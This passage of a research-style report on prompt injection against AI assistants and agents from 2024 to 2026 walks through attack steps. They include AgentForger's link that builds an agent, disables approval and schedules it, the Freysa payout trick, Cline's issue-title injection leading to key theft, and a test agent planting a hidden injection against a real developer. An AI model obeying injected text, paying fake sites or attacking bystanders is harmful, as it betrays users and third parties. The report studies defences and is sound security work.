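Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published the attack on 15 June 2026. Cato's image attack, reported later that summer, also sent data out through Bing. Either Microsoft's fix had not blocked that route, or Cato had found another Bing function that could send data out.

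SearchLeak's severity ratings were inconsistent. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical under its own system, although Microsoft's 2023 classification rates data theft that needs a click only "Important". According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. They may have disagreed about whether a click counts as user interaction, since changing the user-interaction value alone can account for the gap.

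### RovoBlast: one link for every customer

Rovo searches Atlassian's products, which companies use to plan projects and keep documents, and can connect to more than 50 other platforms. Atlassian redirected each user to their own organisation, so the link did not have to identify the victim's company, and an attacker could send the same link to everyone.

The researchers rarely had to work around safeguards, and they did not need Reprompt's trick of asking twice. Rovo included a research agent that could browse arbitrary websites in several steps, which provided a way to send the data out. Customers could not fully uninstall Rovo, so Varonis advised them to disconnect systems it did not need and to keep it from accessing legal, personnel and financial records.

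### AgentForger: one click that installed an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents can run on a schedule and use an employee's mail, files and chats. An employee normally builds an agent in a conversation, choosing its tools, deciding which actions need approval, and testing and publishing it. Zenity Labs found that a link could supply the first message of that conversation and that ChatGPT submitted it automatically.

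The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have connected at least one service already. After the click, the builder carried out the attacker's list of tasks:

1. It created an agent and attached the victim's existing connectors, so no new permission screen appeared.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, so that the agent could send mail without asking.
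3. It set up several hourly schedules at different minutes, which together started the agent every five minutes.
4. It published the agent and ran it in preview mode, which acted on the real accounts.

Each time the forged agent ran, it searched the victim's mailbox for emails from the attacker, followed their instructions and sent back the results. The victim had to click once to start the attack, but after that did not have to click anything or open ChatGPT again. Rehberger's 2024 attack through ChatGPT's memory had also fetched new instructions, but only when the victim started talking to ChatGPT.

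Zenity compares this to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a malicious link makes a logged-in user's browser perform an action the user did not intend. The forged action usually makes a single change, such as replacing an account's email address, but here it created an agent that could perform many more actions. The approval setting was meant to keep a person involved in sensitive actions, but the builder allowed the message that created the agent to turn that setting off too.

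Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reports a dozen test scenarios, in which the agent mapped the organisation, collected files and passwords, and impersonated the employee. It also sent phishing messages to colleagues, which compromised more agents. The colleagues would presumably have had to click too, but the link would have come from someone they knew.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the address that carried the attacker's instructions.

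## Attacks on real targets, 2024 to 2026

On 22 November 2024 a public game opened in which people paid to message Freysa, an AI agent guarding a pot of cryptocurrency, and tried to talk it into handing over the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won about $47,000. According to The Decoder, the winner posed as an administrator, stopped the agent from showing security warnings and convinced it that its function for outgoing payments handled incoming ones. The winner then announced a deposit of $100. The agent called the function to accept the deposit, which sent out its whole balance.

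The money was real, so the game showed that a direct injection can trigger a payment. The game is weak evidence of crime, because the players had paid to try this. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, adds that the price of a message rose to $444.36 and that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, still classes the result as harm to property.

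Other counts also mix different kinds of evidence. Brodt and colleagues found that at least 21 of their 36 cases went through four or more stages of an attack, but their list combines researchers' demonstrations with real incidents. The list is therefore better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they have done. EchoLeak and most of the later attacks on assistants were demonstrations, and vendors fixed the flaws before anyone was known to have abused them.

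### What scans of the web found

Real attempts are easiest to find on public websites. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to assess the intent of each passage and whether it fitted the page, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

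The genuine injections were mostly pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, guidance for summaries, or text meant to make assistants recommend a business. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the exfiltration methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many pages it contained. The archive also leaves out most social media.

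*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of prompt injections found on web pages. The researchers processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, and added 3,346 results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They searched for 3,963 phrases and found 31,206 matches, of which they confirmed 15,387 as injections, on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample, roughly one page in 120,000 contained an injection.

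| Apparent aim (an injection can have several) | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were aimed at the model's hidden instructions and four at other secrets. Site operators placed about 80% of all the injections on their own sites, and many were evidently trying to keep AI crawlers away.

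Khodayari and colleagues then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removed the markup showing that an instruction was hidden. In six runs the model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. The search covered only known phrases and would have missed many injections in other languages, so its counts are a minimum. The success rates apply to summaries and could differ for an agent with a longer task.

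In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came to a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring data, that attackers were actively using indirect injection in attacks. It described 12 live cases and 22 techniques for building and hiding the injected text. The most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), but Unit 42 did not give the total used to calculate these percentages.

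It also rated severity by what the attacker wanted, regardless of the chance of success, so a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to work.

Unit 42's strongest case was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", which it had reported in December 2025. One page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. The attackers clearly meant to make money, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a checker in actual use.

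### Pages that tell agents to pay

Some of Unit 42's other cases targeted agents that can spend money, with pages instructing them to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a more elaborate attempt. The attackers built a site that looked like documentation for a software library and pushed it up the search results. The site used hidden text and data meant for search engines to tell a programmer's agent looking for help with an error that it had to buy a $3 licence key. It produced a fake key in return for a cryptocurrency payment, and offered human visitors the same deal.

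Zscaler, which sells security products, built an agent with a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real money. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tried paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official DeBank site. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, no model accepted the fake as genuine. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

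Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own agent. The first site's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Zscaler did not identify any agent that had paid outside the sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary, nevertheless says the campaigns caused financial losses. The vendors' cases also overlap, since Zscaler linked the running-shoe site from Unit 42's report to the same attacker.

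*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. This shows that they see a use for the technique, but not that they have used it successfully.

### Emails for the reader and the assistant

In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample looked like internal mail and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on the sender's reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment and its password, and the attachment led to malware or a stolen login. Hidden text could make an assistant's summary present the email as genuine or urgent, which might draw the attention of a recipient who had overlooked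 it.

The injection made the bait more convincing, but the attack still needed a person to fall for it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no victims. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. Zenity had demonstrated a similar fraud on Copilot in 2024.

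Much of the hidden text in phishing emails is harmless padding that makes the email look innocent to a filter. It contains no instructions, so it is not prompt injection. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports Barracuda's count of emails padded this way. IT Brew described a similar trick that used scraps of a love story. Its source had seen a few dozen cases in a week but none that worked.

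A phishing campaign against Gmail users in August 2025 included hidden instructions for AI. According to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, these targeted the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious messages, and could delay or mislead the analysis.

In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection. Like Barracuda, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, Darktrace sells protection against such attacks and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, which makes its low estimate more credible.

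### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

The best-documented case of real harm involves Cline, an AI coding tool with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered every new issue on the project's GitHub page. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that any GitHub user could open an issue and that Claude could run commands while analysing it. Aikido Security had named this type of weakness PromptPwnd earlier that month.

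The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could exploit it:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper package.
2. Claude installs it, which runs the attacker's program.
3. The program floods a store of files that the project's workflows share. GitHub discards the genuine files to make room, and the program puts altered ones in their place.
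4. That night, the workflow that publishes test versions of Cline loads the altered files, and the attacker steals the keys for publishing releases.

Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, although it had been the hardest model to attack in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Installing a package is routine work for a coding agent, and Claude had no chance to inspect what this one would run.

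Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting a useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry programmers use to install software, and left the exposed one active. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had working keys. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

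On 17 February someone used the remaining key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline replaced that version after about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security company, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. According to Rizwan, nothing else in the package changed except its version number, OpenClaw was legitimate software, and nobody accessed user data. The damage was therefore limited, but the attacker could have distributed malware with the same key.

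The theft of the key and the unauthorised release are certain, but it is only very likely that the thief got in through Claude. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have taken the key, but does not say outright that this one did it that way. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* presents that route as fact, and attributes the attack to a bug hunter who had found Khan's test before Khan published his findings.

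An AI agent carried out another attack through a GitHub issue in 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it in a hacking exercise. The agent, running the model Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a real developer's projects would give it access to its target. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the agent hid a prompt injection for coding assistants in an issue, where it didn't show on the normal page. According to SC Media, the developer found the injection while investigating a malicious code change from the same agent.

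### Have attackers taken up zero-click methods?

| Case | What the victim had to do | Confirmed harm from the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent advertisement | Nothing to get it approved; buyers still had to order and pay | None |
| Fake software documentation | Give a coding task to an agent that could pay by itself | None outside Zscaler's test |
| Barracuda's phishing email | Use an assistant that summarised it, then open the attachment or a link | None reported |
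| Cline | Nothing by the maintainers; other users installed or updated the program | Very probably a stolen key and an unauthorised release |
| Issue written by Mythos 5 | Have a coding assistant read the issue | None |

If the thief did get in through Claude, the Cline attack was zero-click in the strict sense, because the workflow started by itself and nobody at Cline had to open the issue or ask Claude about it. The pages that target agents' payments are zero-click only in the looser sense, since someone has to give the agent a task. There is no sign that attackers have used EchoLeak's method on a large scale.

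Google says this is because attackers weigh effort against benefit. Indirect injection used to be difficult, and the AI systems it reached often could not reliably carry out a harmful action. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work.

Zero-click thefts are also harder to find. Researchers can scan public websites, but not the private emails, invitations and shared documents that carried the injection in most zero-click demonstrations. A theft like ShadowLeak would not show up on the victim's own network either. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that attacks through mailboxes are rare than that attacks through websites are rare.

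## What removed the user's steps, and what puts them back

The twelve cases below run from a Twitter bot that strangers took over in 2022 to an unauthorised software release in 2026. The second column leaves out settings the victim had changed earlier, such as connecting a mailbox.

| Case | What the victim had to do | Who could be reached | Damage shown | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
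| Remoteli.io's bot, 2022 | Nothing | The company running the bot | Offensive public replies, leaked instructions | Yes, the company |
| Bing Chat "data pirate", 2023 | Open a page, start a chat, give a name, click a link | Edge users who let Bing Chat read pages and opened a poisoned one | The user's name | None; researchers played the victims |
| ChatGPT with Zapier, 2023 | Ask ChatGPT to read the attacker's page | Users who had connected a mailbox | A 20-word summary of one email | None reported |
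| Morris II, first version, 2024 | Nothing | Users of an assistant the researchers built | Addresses and phone numbers, spread to other assistants | None; laboratory only |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Ask for a stored key, click a link | Members of the attacker's workspace | The key | None known to Slack |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Ask about the attacker's email, click a link | Copilot users with an email address | Login codes, sales figures | None reported |
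| SpAIware, 2024 | Have ChatGPT read a poisoned page or file once | Users of ChatGPT's macOS app | All later conversations | None reported |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Copilot users with an email address | Sensitive data from the context window | None known |
| Gemini invitations, 2025 | Ask about meetings, then usually make another remark | Gemini users whose calendar accepted the invitation | Opened windows, a video call, meeting titles | None; researchers' own accounts |
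| Copilot Studio agent, 2025 | Nothing | Companies whose agents answer outside email | Customer records | None reported |
| AgentForger, 2026 | Click one link | Users of ChatGPT's Workspace Agents with a connected service | A lasting agent with the victim's access | None reported |
| Cline, 2026 | Nothing by the maintainers | The project and people who installed its program | Very probably a stolen key and an unauthorised release | Yes; about 4,000 downloads |

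The number of steps the user must take has not fallen steadily, but one ordinary action can now do far more harm than it once did. In early 2023, an attack that needed four steps from the victim exposed a name. Three years later, a single click gave the attacker an agent with access to the victim's mailbox.

Remoteli.io and Cline are the only cases with real victims. In both, software read text that anyone could post publicly and acted on it without waiting for a person, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

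### Five features that did the victim's part

Vendors added these features to save their users work. Each also took over something that attackers had needed from the victim.

Once assistants retrieved documents themselves, the user no longer had to choose the poisoned one. In the 2023 attack on Google's Bard, the victim had to bring the attacker's shared document into a conversation. In GeminiJack, two years later, an employee's ordinary search retrieved the attacker's document. Brodt and colleagues write that sharing the document was enough to trigger the theft, but an employee also had to run a search.

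Automatic image loading removed the final click. Reddy and Gujral describe one version of EchoLeak that used a link, which the user had to click, and another that used an image, which loaded without a click. Both still required the user to ask Copilot a question.

With connectors, the victim no longer had to supply the data. The "data pirate" had to coax a name out of the user in conversation, but once users had connected their mailboxes to ChatGPT through Zapier, a poisoned page could make ChatGPT fetch an email by itself.

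Memory removed the need to repeat the attack. When Bing Chat leaked a conversation through an image in 2023, the attacker got only that conversation, and the victim had to return to a poisoned page for the attacker to get more. SpAIware needed only one visit because its instructions stayed in the assistant's memory.

Events can now start an agent, so an attack can run without a request from the victim. Zenity's 2025 attack on Salesforce's Einstein started only when an employee asked a question, but its attack on a Copilot Studio agent that year started when the attacker's email arrived.

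### What one step is worth

An invented example shows how much these features can matter. An attacker tries to reach 10,000 people, and three things must happen before any of them loses data: the assistant reads the attacker's text, the model obeys it, and the data gets out. If the chances are independent, the expected number of victims is

10,000 × *r* × *m* × *e*

where *r* is the share of people whose assistant reads the text, *m* is the chance that the model obeys and *e* is the chance that the data then leaves. Suppose that 2% open the attacker's page and ask about it, the model obeys half the time and 10% click the link.

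| Arrangement | *r* | *m* | *e* | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user opens the page, asks about it and clicks | 2% | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| An image replaces the click | 2% | 50% | 100% | 100 |
| Retrieval finds the text, but the user must click | 40% | 50% | 10% | 200 |
| Retrieval finds the text and an image replaces the click | 40% | 50% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Every incoming message starts an agent | 100% | 50% | 100% | 5,000 |

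The attacker's text and the model are equally good in every row, so the increase from 10 to 2,000 victims comes from two product features alone.

The table omits memory and connectors because they mainly raise the loss per victim. If an attack hits 100 people and each has 30 conversations before the vendor fixes the flaw, an injection stored in memory exposes 3,000 conversations, while an ordinary one exposes 100.

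The calculation assumes that the text reaches everyone, but a spam filter may stop most of the emails, and some calendars accept invitations only from known senders. It also treats all victims alike, although an attacker can steal little through an assistant that lacks permission to read mail. Finally, it assumes that everyone uses the same product. If only 3,000 of the 10,000 use the assistant that the attack was written for, every figure falls by 70%. The vendor may also be able to stop the attack for all of those users with one change on its own servers.

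The three chances may not be independent either. People who open strange pages are probably more likely than others to click strange links. A 50% chance that the model obeys could mean that each attempt succeeds or fails at random, or that the text always works on one version of the model and never on another. In the second case, if all of an attacker's targets have the same version, the text works on all of them or none.

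### Longer attacks, in an uneven sample

Brodt and colleagues measure a different kind of progress by counting how many stages of their seven-stage kill chain each attack passes through. Their 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached at least four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. No attack went beyond five stages.

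The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract, at least 15 in its introduction and 22 in its table of results by period. The individual case entries also add up to 22, while 15 is the figure for the last period alone.

How the researchers chose and scored the cases matters more than this discrepancy. They chose prominent cases, and the three from 2023 do not include the attacks through Zapier, Bard or Writer. They scored the 2023 study by Greshake and colleagues at three stages, although in its mock applications an injection saved itself to memory, fetched new instructions and spread through an address book. They scored Morris II, from 2024, at five stages, although it also ran only on an assistant that its researchers had built. If they had scored both studies the same way, 2023 would have had a long attack too. The later rise also depends on a few cases,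 since two more long attacks in 2024 would have put that year ahead of 2025–2026.

The counts are still reasonable evidence that attacks on real products lasted longer and spread further once those products had memory and connections to other services. But they do not measure what the victim had to do. For example, Reprompt needed a click and passes through five stages, while EchoLeak needed no click and passes through four.

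### Blocking the way out

The simplest defence is to stop the chat window from loading outside images. The attack then works only if the user clicks a link, as in Johann Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot. In the invented example, this change cuts the number of victims from 2,000 to 200. Removing outside links as well would cut the number to zero for this route.

These defences can have gaps. EchoLeak got past Copilot's blocks on both links and images. Lists of approved domains can also go out of date. Brodt and colleagues cite ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in which an attacker could pay $5 for an expired domain that was still on the approved list and send customer data there.

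Blocking exfiltration also doesn't stop attacks that don't depend on it. Copilot could still display a false account number, and Gemini could still open a window.

### Google's measures and the ratings before and after

Google combined several defences after Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks on Gemini. Gemini now requires the user's explicit approval before risky operations involving mail and files, other apps or household devices, which restores a user step before the harmful action. Google also improved how it removes suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out injected instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences were robust, but gave no success rates in its statement.

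Nassi and colleagues report that they rated 73% of the threats High to Critical before any new measures, but their list shows 10 of 14, or 71%. After those measures, they rated six threats Medium, four Low and four Very Low.

These later ratings are not a test of Google's work. The researchers rescored the threats on paper, assuming that a developer had adopted five measures they recommend:

- keep each agent's context separate from the others';
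- stop agents from starting one another, and ask the user before one agent uses several tools in a row;
- screen inputs and outputs with fixed rules, for example for the symbol that calls an agent;
- refuse certain actions, or ask the user first, once outside data has entered the conversation;
- run the request with and without the outside data, and ask the user if the results differ.

Gemini already had the first of these and part of the second when the attacks succeeded.

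The ratings are lower because Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level skill in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and several months to get past all five measures. Their six likelihood factors then average 7/6, or 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". If an attacker could prepare in less than a month, the average would be 1.33, and all six threats rated Medium would return to High. The score for user interaction stays at 2 for nearly every threat, so the improvement comes from making the attacker's work harder, not from changing the user's part in the attack.

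### Do people read approval prompts?

Three of the five measures rely at least partly on asking the user. An approval prompt hinders an attack only if people consider what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its programming agent, who stop paying close attention after many requests to run commands or change files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a better test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

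Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. If the same rates applied to the 2,000 victims in the invented example, approval prompts would leave 1,728 victims and the classifier would leave 220.

The testers' rate may not carry over to ordinary use. Working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment used planted dangerous commands and did not involve prompt injection. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. But its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the testers' result: 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a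 quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Users do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are presumably about the plan's quality rather than security, but they suggest that people examine a decision when it is infrequent and affects the result they want. Asking for approval may therefore make more sense for a bank transfer than for one of dozens of file operations.

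Anthropic chose to remove most of the prompts. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in late October the company announced the same change for most of its apps. A vendor has again removed one of the user's steps, this time to improve security, and given the task to software.

A classifier does not tire, but an attacker who finds a way past it can reuse the method on many people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

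Approval also has to be out of the agent's reach, which it was not in AgentForger.

### Limits after an agent has read a stranger's text

A developer can instead restrict what the agent may do, regardless of how injected text influences the model. In one such design, the agent plans its steps before it reads any outside content. If Maria asks for supplier prices, her assistant plans to search her mail and write a summary. The attacker's newsletter then cannot add a step that opens a web address. Brodt and colleagues caution that injected text can still affect the content of the permitted steps, so Maria might get false prices.

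An attacker can get round such a plan with a delayed trigger, such as the user's word of thanks in the attacks on Gemini, because the assistant treats the user's next remark as a new request. Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would bar the assistant from starting other agents or writing to its memory once a tool has brought in outside data. This would be less convenient, because a user who has Gemini read out an invitation and then wants it to turn on the heating would have to confirm the request or start again.

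A stronger design gives untrusted text to a second model, separate from the one that handles the user's request. Brodt and colleagues review 21 kinds of defence and place only two wholly in the category of those that prevent an attack. These are this separation and sandboxing, which confines the agent's actions to an isolated environment. They rate both as expensive to build and as a serious restriction on what the product can do. They say user confirmation reduces the risk but fails when people make mistakes. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they did not test the defences against one another.

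### Models that refuse more often

The remaining approach is to make the model less likely to obey injected instructions. Developers report tests of this in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, but some report more than others. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use in spring 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included one test of known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

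The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The added safeguards are probes that screen incoming text for injected instructions. The browser test also added auto mode's check on outgoing actions. The attacker had 10 attempts at each browser scenario and 200 at each of the others.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, model alone | With added safeguards | Scenarios that still failed at least once |
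|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Screen control, July | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, July | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, September | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, September | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

Resistance to these attacks improved greatly within a few months. In February, VentureBeat reports, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a screen succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. The rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The added safeguards also provide much of the resistance, especially in the browser, where they made even the weaker Opus 4.8 almost as resistant as its successor.

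The coding results are less reassuring. Opus 5 did nearly five times worse in September than in July on a test the two cards describe almost identically, probably because the attacker had improved. At least one attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in nearly half of the scenarios, despite the probes. Anthropic notes that the tests favour the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks discovery with each attempt.

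A benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan allows some comparison between developers. In September, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the chance was between 24% and 53%. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% in July but 4.8% on the newer, larger set of attacks, so a result applies only to the attacks tested.

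Automated checks help other companies' models as well. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

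Opus 5 had no failures in Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios, an excellent result that is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in the browser, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, so the test doesn't measure how often poisoned content reaches an agent, which depends on retrieval and other product features.

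In the invented example, these results concern *m*, the chance that the model obeys. If *m* fell from 50% to 1% while retrieval and automatic image loading stayed in place, the attack would hit 40 people instead of 2,000. That is still four times the 10 people it hit when victims had to open the page, ask about it and click. To bring the number back down to 10, *m* would have to fall to 0.25%.
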